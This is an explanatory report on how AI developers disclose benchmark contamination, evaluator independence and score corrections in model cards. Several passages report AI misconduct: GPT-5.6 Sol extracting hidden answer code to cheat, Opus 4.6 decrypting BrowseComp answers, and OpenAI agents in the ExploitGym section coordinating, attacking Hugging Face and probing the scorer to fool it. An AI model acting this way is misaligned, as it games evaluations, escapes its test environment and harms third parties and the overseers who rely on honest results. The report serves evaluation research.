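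OpenAI published one strong example of contamination for each developer, and they are not equally convincing. GPT-5.2 received the identifier of a Django task and a fragment of its description, about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It reproduced the condition that the fix had added, which checks for a missing username or password. A good programmer could infer the username check from the hint, but the hint doesn't mention passwords.

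Claude Opus 4.5 was asked about a bug fix in Astropy, a library for astronomers. It named the right file and function, and quoted a two-line comment and the four lines of code below it word for word. The fix deleted those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the bug was fixed. The model could have learned them there, and an agent taking the test could read them in the file. This shows that Opus 4.5 had memorised part of Astropy, but it is weaker evidence that the model knew the solution.

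Gemini 3 Flash provided the clearest case. The prompt contained only the identifier of another Django task, which gave no hint of the bug or its fix. The model still explained that the bug let usernames end with a line break, and it reproduced the corrected code with the right line numbers.

OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training. It did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, so the probe can't show which model had the most exposure. OpenAI also chose models that don't reason at length before answering, and acknowledged that they probably differ in capability. Recall also doesn't show how much exposure raised a score. The username bug in the Gemini example took a very small change to fix, and a leading model might well have solved it without having seen the solution. The probe therefore provides evidence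 about m in the earlier formula, but none about p.

The same probe found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, but the cases were much rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete repair. That result applies only to the models OpenAI tested, and Pro's public tasks have had more time to enter the training data of newer models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in evaluation, notes that every detection method looks for past contamination and none can certify that a benchmark will stay clean.

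### The checks in Anthropic's cards

The Mythos Preview card reports a full memorisation screen for SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. Anthropic had a Claude model compare each solution with the original repair and estimate the probability, from 0 to 1, that the tested model had memorised the repair. Anthropic told the Claude model to look for signs such as distinctive comments and to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule-based check looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models in the comparison, Anthropic marked the whole task as suspect.

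It then recalculated the scores without the suspect tasks, at every possible threshold. At 0.7, a setting meant to catch as many cases as possible, the screen removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by no more than 3.5 points. The smallest of its three original leads, on Multilingual, was 9.5 points, so at least 6 points of that lead remained.

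Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement, and the screen supports this well for its own models but is less informative about the scores themselves. Scores for Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell as Anthropic put the suspect tasks back in, while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. Anthropic says this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks, although a more capable model would also do better on them. The auditor can detect memorisation only when it leaves traces in the code, so it would miss a model that remembered the approach but wrote the code differently. Because Anthropic screened only Claude models, the results don't show whether memorisation affected the 13-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on Verified.

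BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts online. To estimate how many answers Mythos Preview had memorised, Anthropic ran it without web access or extended reasoning, and it answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of these answers came after long deductions, so Anthropic also looked only at short responses, of which 15.1% were correct, and considered that figure a better upper bound on memorisation.

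The model scored 86.9% with tools. Suppose it had memorised 15.1% of all the answers. Without memorisation, its score would be 71.8% if it failed all of those questions, or 84.6% if it answered them correctly as often as the rest. The second figure is more plausible because the model was very good at the task, but the 2.3-point drop is still large compared with its 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have memorised answers too, which would make the effect on the lead smaller.

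BrowseComp has also leaked during tests. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), answers have spread through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a model can come across them in its search results. In some runs, Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Encryption keeps answers out of a text search, but an agent that can find the key and write code can still decrypt them.

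Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that Anthropic runs both with and without web access. In runs with access, Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam, and the card for Fable 5.1 lists them. Another Claude model then reads every transcript and flags answers that seem to have come from such sites. Anthropic marks confirmed cases as wrong, even though the model might have answered some of them correctly by itself. The cards' HLE sections don't give the number of answers affected, so readers can't tell how often the blocking failed.

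Blocking sites is difficult. In internal testing, Anthropic found that a model with an unrestricted tool for opening web pages could run its own code through public websites and make any web request. For the Fable 5.1 tests, the company therefore limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, a government draft on benchmark testing warns that web access can introduce contamination and undermine the benchmark.

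Anthropic omitted one score, for MMMU-Pro, and explained why in the card. The test is based on material such as university exams and textbooks, and Anthropic found that a large fraction of the test's images were in its training data. It couldn't estimate the effect as it had for CharXiv, because few of the questions were easy to rewrite at the same difficulty. Readers also learn from this explanation that other developers' MMMU-Pro scores may deserve the same suspicion.

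### Secret tests and the people who can inspect them

A sequestered test keeps its questions hidden from developers. On 27 July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a programme of such tests called the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's *FAQs* describe it as voluntary testing on "blind data" in a closed environment. The programme begins with models that interpret images, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety video.

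Researchers and other specialists contribute unpublished datasets, each with a task, and NIST runs leading models on them. Developers can also submit their own models and get detailed results and comparisons with competitors. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* gave August 2026 as the start of testing. The programme will expand in four phases, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST has warned that results from the few early datasets shouldn't be taken to predict general performance, and that publishing the results doesn't mean the government approves a product.

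Keeping a benchmark secret protects against exact copies much better than against related material. An unpublished genomics dataset, for example, may still resemble published ones. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* notes that even restricted benchmarks can enter training indirectly, such as when one model is trained on another's outputs. Developers that submit many versions of a model can use the scores to learn which changes help, even if they never see a question.

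When a benchmark is secret, outsiders can't find its mistakes. OpenAI could identify broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because it had the public tasks and their tests. Most FrontierMath problems are private, and Epoch AI's first estimate of their error rate was far too low. More readers might have found those errors sooner, but they would also have spread the problems themselves. With a secret test, buyers have to trust its owner's quality control instead of the developer's claims about contamination.

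Test owners can make private questions easier to check by publishing a sample, letting independent specialists inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement, or releasing old questions once they have replaced them. Releasing old questions lets anyone check past scores, but only after buyers have relied on them. For a model card, the best evidence is probably a public score alongside a private one on tasks of similar difficulty. Readers can then inspect the public questions and compare the two scores to judge whether the model's familiarity with those questions affected its public score.

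### Five levels of disclosure

A card's contamination posture is what the developer says about contamination: the checks it ran and their results, or an admission that it ran none. Postures can differ from one benchmark to the next within a card, so each score needs its own. They fall on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Level | What the developer discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Silence | Nothing about contamination | Fable 5.1 on SWE-Bench Pro |
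| 1. Admission | That exposure is possible or known, with no measurement of its effect | Mythos 5.1 on ArXivMath |
| 2. Method | What the developer did, but not what it found | Fable 5.1 on HLE with web access |
| 3. Method and result | What the check found and what it suggests about the score | Mythos Preview on BrowseComp |
| 4. Second score | All of the above, plus the score without suspect tasks | Mythos Preview on SWE-Bench Pro |

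The scale measures disclosure, so a level 4 score can be more contaminated than a level 0 score. It also shows that disclosure can vary within one company. In April 2026 Anthropic published a full contamination screen for SWE-Bench Pro and found signs of memorisation. In September the Fable 5.1 card reported a score of 81.2% on the same benchmark and described no such check, although the model's knowledge extended to June 2026, nine months after the benchmark's release.

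To reach level 3, a developer needs to describe the check well enough for a reader to judge it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends recording the kind of exposure the check looked for, the access it required, the data used to calibrate it, how often it raises false alarms, and the time between the benchmark's release and the training cutoff. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues for much the same standard on leaderboards, including leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

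A second score should be interpreted with care because the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the ones removed. If a model's score drops from 80% to 76% after a contamination screen, memorization may have added 4 points to the original score, or the removed tasks may have been easy for every model. Publishing other models' scores on the same reduced set, as Anthropic did for its older models, helps readers distinguish between these explanations.

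### Why an admission is worth more than silence

ArXivMath takes its problems from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on the 49 problems from June 2026, against 86.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says in the card that the model's training data may overlap with that month, that it has "not verified this", and that it can't rule out some contamination.

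The admission matters because the 4.6-point lead corresponds to about two problems out of 49, so exposure to two or three abstracts could account for all of it. Readers can also see from it that running both models on problems from July or later would be a simple way to settle the matter. Anthropic could also have searched its training data for the 49 abstracts, and a reader may fairly ask why it didn't. Without the admission, a reader would not know whether the developer had found nothing, found a problem or never looked.

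Developers can reasonably object that admitting to a possible leak invites readers to discount their score, while a rival that says nothing keeps its score intact. At the launch of Grok 4.5, for example, Cursor disclosed in a footnote that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage of unclear size on CursorBench. The newsletter *Model Drop* called the advantage "unearned" and the footnote "buried", and counted both against the launch. Outsiders would probably never have found out about the leak if Cursor had said nothing.

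Developers are penalised for disclosing contamination only because readers treat silence as a sign that a score is clean. If three developers know that their scores are inflated by 0, 4 and 8 points, and none of them discloses it, a sensible buyer instead deducts the average, 4 points, from each score. The developer with no inflation then gains by saying so. The other two now average 6 points, so the one with 4 also gains by disclosing, and the buyer can infer that the last has 8. Economists call this unravelling, and it makes disclosure the better choice for every developer except the one with the most inflation.

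In real markets, however, many developers don't know their own figure because they never checked, and checking costs money. Most buyers compare headline scores without reading footnotes, so they don't discount the scores of developers that disclose nothing. The objection is therefore right when disclosure is optional and readers are inattentive. But it would be better to make silence visible than to excuse it, by printing the posture level beside every score in a comparison table. A developer that had checked nothing would then have to choose between a 0 for saying nothing and a 1 for admitting it.

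Developers could also turn admissions into boilerplate. A developer could reach level 1 on every score by attaching "some contamination cannot be ruled out", but readers would learn nothing, because that is true of almost any public benchmark. An admission should count only if it names the benchmark, the likely route of contamination and the check that the developer skipped. Anthropic's note on ArXivMath does this in three sentences. Cursor's footnote identifies the leaked data and says the company has removed it for future models.

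## Who ran the test, and how independent they were

Only the developer can search its own training data, so readers have to take most contamination checks on trust. The same is true of the number of variants it tried and the runs it left out. An outside evaluator can verify some of this, and cards often mention "third-party" or "external" testing as a reason to believe a score. But "third party" means only that an organisation other than the developer produced the result. It leaves open at least seven questions:

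- Who wrote the benchmark? A developer that commissions the tasks may also get to see the answers.
- Who ran it? The tester picks the scaffold, the settings and the number of attempts.
- Who graded the answers, and decided what counted as cheating?
- Who paid? An evaluator that hopes for more work from a client has a reason not to embarrass it.
- Who chose what to test? A narrow brief can keep a model's weakest area out of a report that contains no false statement.
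- Who saw the results first? A developer with early sight can correct errors, but it can also prepare its publicity or change the model.
- Who could delay or edit publication?

A developer's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose outside testers write 100 reports, 30 of them unfavourable, and developers block half of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see 85 reports, 15 of them unfavourable, so the unfavourable share falls from 30% to 18%.

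Some organisations use finer labels. Reuel and colleagues' database has a "collaborative" category alongside first-party and third-party, although it relies on how the reporting organisation describes the relationship. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* marks each of its 15 evaluation reports as either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Twelve are partnerships, and the other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and test without asking the developer.

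### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The independent nonprofit Epoch AI wrote the FrontierMath test, but OpenAI paid for it. Epoch launched the benchmark in November 2024 with problems by professional mathematicians. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them; earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch then added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after someone complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known about it.

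Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a holdout set that Epoch was still completing. Epoch said that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by using the questions to choose between model versions or to decide how much computation to allow. When Epoch ran the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. That gap doesn't prove misuse either, since the two tests differed in model version, problems and probably computation.

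The main harm was that readers who saw the score in December 2024 thought OpenAI had no involvement in the test. One sentence beside the score could have prevented this: "OpenAI commissioned this benchmark and holds most of its problems and solutions." A list of the evaluator's donors is not a substitute. Epoch AI's *Funders*, for example, covers donations of $70,000 or more, but not fees for commissioned work.

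### Do developers' own scores mislead?

Epoch AI looked for signs that developers inflate their scores on GPQA Diamond. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score with the one Epoch measured. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. The largest excess was for Llama 4 Maverick, with a published score of 69.8% and an Epoch score of 67%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

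The comparison is good evidence against large exaggerations but could easily miss small ones. Epoch's standard errors ran from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to inflate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points for Epoch to detect it. The pooled results are more informative. Mistral published no score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers published, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average excess was 1.1 points. Using Epoch's standard errors, a rough 95% range for the average runs from 1 point too low to 3 points too high. Developers may gain a point or so on GPQA by choosing favourable settings, or the excess may be chance.

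Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of those groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Epoch asked whether developers' scores are too high, while the 94 groups include gaps in either direction, and some disagreements don't involve a developer. For instance, the two conflicting MMLU-Pro scores for "Llama 3.2" came from Hugging Face and Arcadia Impact. Epoch also ran every model itself on a single multiple-choice test that needs no scaffold. Reuel and colleagues collected whatever scores organisations had published, and these differed in prompts, settings and sometimes model size.

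Some of the gaps are also due to chance, since the 5% threshold ignores sampling error. On a mathematics contest with 30 problems, two problems are worth 6.7 points, and a model's score can easily change by that much between runs. In a wider count of models and benchmarks with more than one reporting party, Reuel and colleagues found that the share above the threshold was 7.2%, so it would be wrong to conclude that half of all scores are disputed.

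It is likely that developers usually report real results from conditions they chose, and that other testers often choose different ones. If so, an outside rerun is more useful for showing how much a score depends on those conditions than for catching lies. Confirming one benchmark score also doesn't show that the rest of a card is accurate. Outside testing confirmed Meta's GPQA score for Maverick, but the Chatbot Arena rating Meta featured prominently belonged to a different version of the model.

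### From a public interface to internal records

How much an outsider can verify depends on what the developer lets them see. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that involves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels and match them to the Code's wording:

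| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Matching term in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internal values, such as the probability of each token | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A release with a significant jump in capability |
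| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The matching is the paper's own interpretation, and its authors expect the standards to change. Below AL1, an evaluator has no access before release and can test only the commercial product. Safeguards may then hide what the model can do, and usage limits may keep the evaluator from doing enough runs for a reliable result.

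Black-box access may include the model's written reasoning and a version without safeguards, which help an evaluator tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Grey-box access makes some scores more precise. An evaluator who can read the probability that the model gives to each answer doesn't have to estimate it from repeated attempts.

The time evaluators get matters as much as their access. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that gave evaluators anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week. An evaluator with that little time may have to publish a low score without finding out whether the model or the scaffold caused it.

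Access levels describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a separate scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Its four AI Assurance Levels apply to a company's safety and security claims, but the same reasoning works for benchmark scores:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can mostly speak only about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
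- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider look at the company as a whole. They consider it a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

If that assessment is right, no outside evaluation cited in a card today can rule out that the developer misled the evaluator, for example by supplying a different snapshot or withholding records. Several of the paper's contributors work at organisations that evaluate or audit AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. That makes their admission that the higher levels are out of reach more credible.

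### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and began its published summary with a note on its independence. OpenAI gave METR the final snapshot and a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. METR could read both models' outputs and the raw chain of thought, which is generous for black-box access. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and shared reports of internal incidents.

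METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
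|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer that ran and graded the same test itself could have put any one of them in its card. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluation can therefore rest on the developer's own results, and a developer that cites one in its card should say where it does.

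METR also worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Both sides understood informally that the review was about confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

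Readers shouldn't take an evaluator's silence as approval. METR's confidentiality policy (2026) bars staff from commenting on AI companies based on non-public information. It also restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames.

### The Hugging Face investigation

A few weeks later OpenAI invited METR to investigate a failure in one of its own benchmark runs. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

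The agents had already worked out how ExploitGym generates its "flags", the pieces of data that prove a successful hack. They held back because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not set up that check, so the cheat would have worked. Someone who saw only the final scores would have counted those attempts as successes. The investigators could see the problem because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 full transcripts and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.

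*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one visit, but invited them back and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It also capped direct quotations from the agents' reasoning at 30, although the private version of the report had over 100. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation from the work.

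METR took no payment, but its need for access still affected the report. Wijk and colleagues edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. This disclosure is valuable because readers told only that METR took no payment could assume that OpenAI had no influence.

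According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants later investigations to go further by letting outside experts run the models involved and analyse the training data.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

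OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

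The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three deny leaking to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or narrowing METR's access.

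The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't publish, and the researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed. According to its list of updates, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents on 22 October. So OpenAI had not blocked publication, though METR may have run the test before the dismissals.

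Outside evaluators rely on a company's employees to explain how a dataset was built or which logs are missing. If those employees don't know what they may say, the evaluator will get less information and may never find out what it missed. Written rules on who may answer an evaluator's questions, and what they may share, would protect both the company's secrets and its staff. A model card could state whether such rules existed.

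### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, argues for selective outside testing. It wants evaluators to receive only the information they need, because training data and model weights are valuable and details of safeguards could help attackers. Few people are skilled at testing AI and also know a field such as biosecurity. Thorough replication also takes time and computing power, so the Forum would match the depth of testing to the risk, with limited checks for models far from dangerous thresholds.

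These are real constraints. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders who can see a model's token probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Critics reply that other industries solved similar problems long ago. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts, logs of every file opened, reading rooms on the company's premises, and interfaces that let evaluators analyze a model without receiving its weights. A dedicated liaison can reduce the burden on the developer's staff. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and with security firms they hire to break into their systems. They want developers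 to be able to correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions.

The critics have the better argument on publication. The risk of a leak justifies restricting what an evaluator can copy or quote, and perhaps a short review for confidential details, but not a right to block an unfavourable conclusion. The shortage of experts is a stronger objection, because a rushed evaluation by people who don't know the field can be worse than none.

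The Forum's report also describes several kinds of work that can be taken for outside testing. Some evaluators repeat or review a developer's tests, some apply their own methods, and some specialists help the developer build tests for internal use. OpenAI says that outside teams apply their own methods in its independent lab work. The Forum adds that sufficiently independent staff inside the company can sometimes carry out open-ended assessments. Specialists who help write an internal test may improve it a great deal, but that work doesn't produce an independent score.

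### Who pays the evaluator

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, or donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. It lists foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept free use of companies' models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth for the Hugging Face investigation.

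In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. The credits for that investigation come to roughly 0.6% of this sum, so METR could probably have paid for them. But only the developer can grant access to unreleased models and internal records, and METR's need for that access is a second source of pressure, which refusing payment doesn't remove.

Donations also have limits, because donors may care more about some risks than others and can stop giving. Smaller evaluators may not be able to raise enough to work without fees. Miles Brundage's auditing organisation, AVERI, took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six of the companies. Brundage suggested pooled industry funding as a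 way to finance audits on a large scale.

In a pooled scheme, developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and the fund would pay the evaluators. A developer that disliked a report could not respond by hiring a different evaluator. But if the developers control the fund's board, they can still jointly cut off a critical evaluator's funding, and if each developer picks its own evaluator from an approved list, the lenient ones will get more work. A body outside the industry would need to assign evaluators and make the contributions hard to withdraw. Brundage and colleagues recommend related safeguards that would help under any payment model: standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies.

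### Vouching for details that are too dangerous to publish

Some details should not appear in a card. To judge a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, readers would need to see the questions and the model's answers, but publishing these could itself help someone make one. The developer can instead use attestation, in which an outside body with the right expertise examines the material and publishes a signed statement of what it checked.

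If a card states that a model answered 38% of 120 hazardous questions correctly, the outside body could count the questions, recalculate the score from the raw results, regrade a sample of answers, and confirm that the tested snapshot is the one being sold. Its statement would list the claims it had confirmed, those it could not confirm, and those it had accepted from the developer without checking. Readers would learn that the 38% figure accurately reports the test result, and perhaps that experts consider the questions relevant, but they would not get a second, independent score.

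METR already does something similar. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, it read the passages that the company intended to withhold and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. The Hugging Face report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Secure enclaves could extend the method to material that a developer won't hand over. In these sealed computing environments, an outsider can run agreed analyses and take away only the results. They are still awkward to use; Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties have to be online at once.

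An attestation is worth little if the outside body can only approve or stay silent. The body needs the right to publish that it refused to attest, with a general reason that reveals nothing dangerous. The attestation should also name the model snapshot and expire when the developer changes the model or its safeguards, since Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days.

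### What to disclose about each outside evaluator

A card should give the following details for every outside evaluation it cites. The right-hand column fills them in for GPT-5.6 Sol from METR's published account:

| Field | What the developer should state | METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and role | Who did the work, and whether they reran a test, applied their own or reviewed documents | METR, with its own software tasks |
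| Model snapshot | The version tested, and whether it matches the released one | The final snapshot and a "railfree" version |
| Access | What the evaluator could see and do | Queries through an interface, with raw chain of thought |
| Information supplied | Records and claims from the developer, and which of them the evaluator verified | Questionnaire answers, benchmark scores and incident reports |
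| Time allowed | Dates of access and number of working days | Not stated in the summary |
| Scope | Who chose the subject, and what they excluded | METR focused on capability, not alignment |
| Grading | Who decided disputed cases, and by what rule | METR, with results under three rules for cheating |
| Money and other ties | Fees, free credits, and any stake in or funding of the benchmark | No payment; OpenAI has given METR free use of its models |
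| Review before publication | Who saw the report first, and what they could change or block | OpenAI reviewed and approved it, and could block some conclusions |
| Evaluator's own report | A link to the full text | Published on 26 June 2026 |

The link matters because the developer chooses which findings to quote. A card could accurately report METR's view that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, yet leave out that METR considered none of its time-horizon figures robust.

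## Corrections and version history

Accurate scores on a model card can become misleading soon after it is published. On 17 February 2026, Anthropic published its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which listed the model at 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 80.0%. Six days later, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because many of its tests were faulty and models had memorised some of the answers. The scores in Anthropic's card hadn't changed, but they were now a poor basis for choosing between the two models.

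### When to correct a score, annotate it or leave it alone

A developer should correct a claim that was false when published. If the claim was true but later events have made it misleading, the developer should keep the number and add a dated note. A score that still fairly describes a named snapshot under stated conditions can stay as it is.

Sometimes the model behind a product name changes. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress, and it says the work cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. Scores for the 15 August version were still accurate for that version, but ChatGPT users were now getting a different one. A model card should therefore keep the old scores and add a note and the new scores beside them. OpenAI published an addendum that compares the two versions. The comparison tables in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5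 System Card* (2026) are less clear, because the scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the launch scores. Without snapshot identifiers, a reader who finds two scores for one model can't tell whether the model or the test changed.

The benchmark or its scoring rule can change too. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, tends to reward long answers, so in the GPT-5.5 card the company began to adjust for length:

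adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.1 has a raw score of 64.2 and GPT-5.5 has 58.4, but adjusting for answer length reverses their order. GPT-5.1's answers average 4,222 characters, so it loses 13.3 points and drops to 50.9. GPT-5.5's answers average 2,313 characters, so it loses 1.9 points and drops to 56.5. An older, unadjusted score is still a valid record under the old rule, but it needs a note that it should not be compared with the new ones. OpenAI published the raw and adjusted scores and the average lengths, so readers can check the calculation.

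A grading bug usually calls for a correction, because the score was wrong under the developer's own rule. OpenAI used a footnote for one such case in the GPT-5.5 card. The model scored 0.868 on avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. OpenAI was honest in the footnote, but readers would have learned more from a second score that excluded those requests.

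If contamination is found, the developer should correct any false statement about training and either annotate the score or add a second score for a clean subset. If an outside rerun produces a different score, a note is normally enough, since the two testers may have used different settings. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, which sets out the principles of a public database of test results, recommends keeping the developer's result and the outside result side by side. The developer should replace its own score only if someone finds a mistake in the original test.

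### Two corrections in Anthropic's cards

On 6 March 2026 Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An improved detector had found more answers that the models reached by unintended routes. The change logs from Anthropic give these figures:

| Model and setup | Old score | New score | Answers flagged | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | Marked all 3 wrong |
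| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | Reran them; 8 were still correct |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | Marked all 9 wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | Reran them; 5 were still correct |

Because Anthropic published the counts, readers can check the arithmetic. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each is worth about 0.08 percentage points. The counts in the first three rows match the score changes. In the last row, the score fell by the equivalent of seven questions, but the log accounts for only six. A difference of one question hardly matters, but readers couldn't have noticed it if the entry had read only "minor score updates".

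Anthropic also treated the two setups differently. It reran the 22 flagged questions in one setup, and the models answered 13 correctly without the leaks. In the one-agent setup, it marked 12 answers wrong without a rerun. The models would probably have answered some of these correctly in a rerun, so the corrected one-agent scores may be slightly too low. Anthropic rechecked only the best one-agent configuration, so other scores on the same charts may still include leaked answers.

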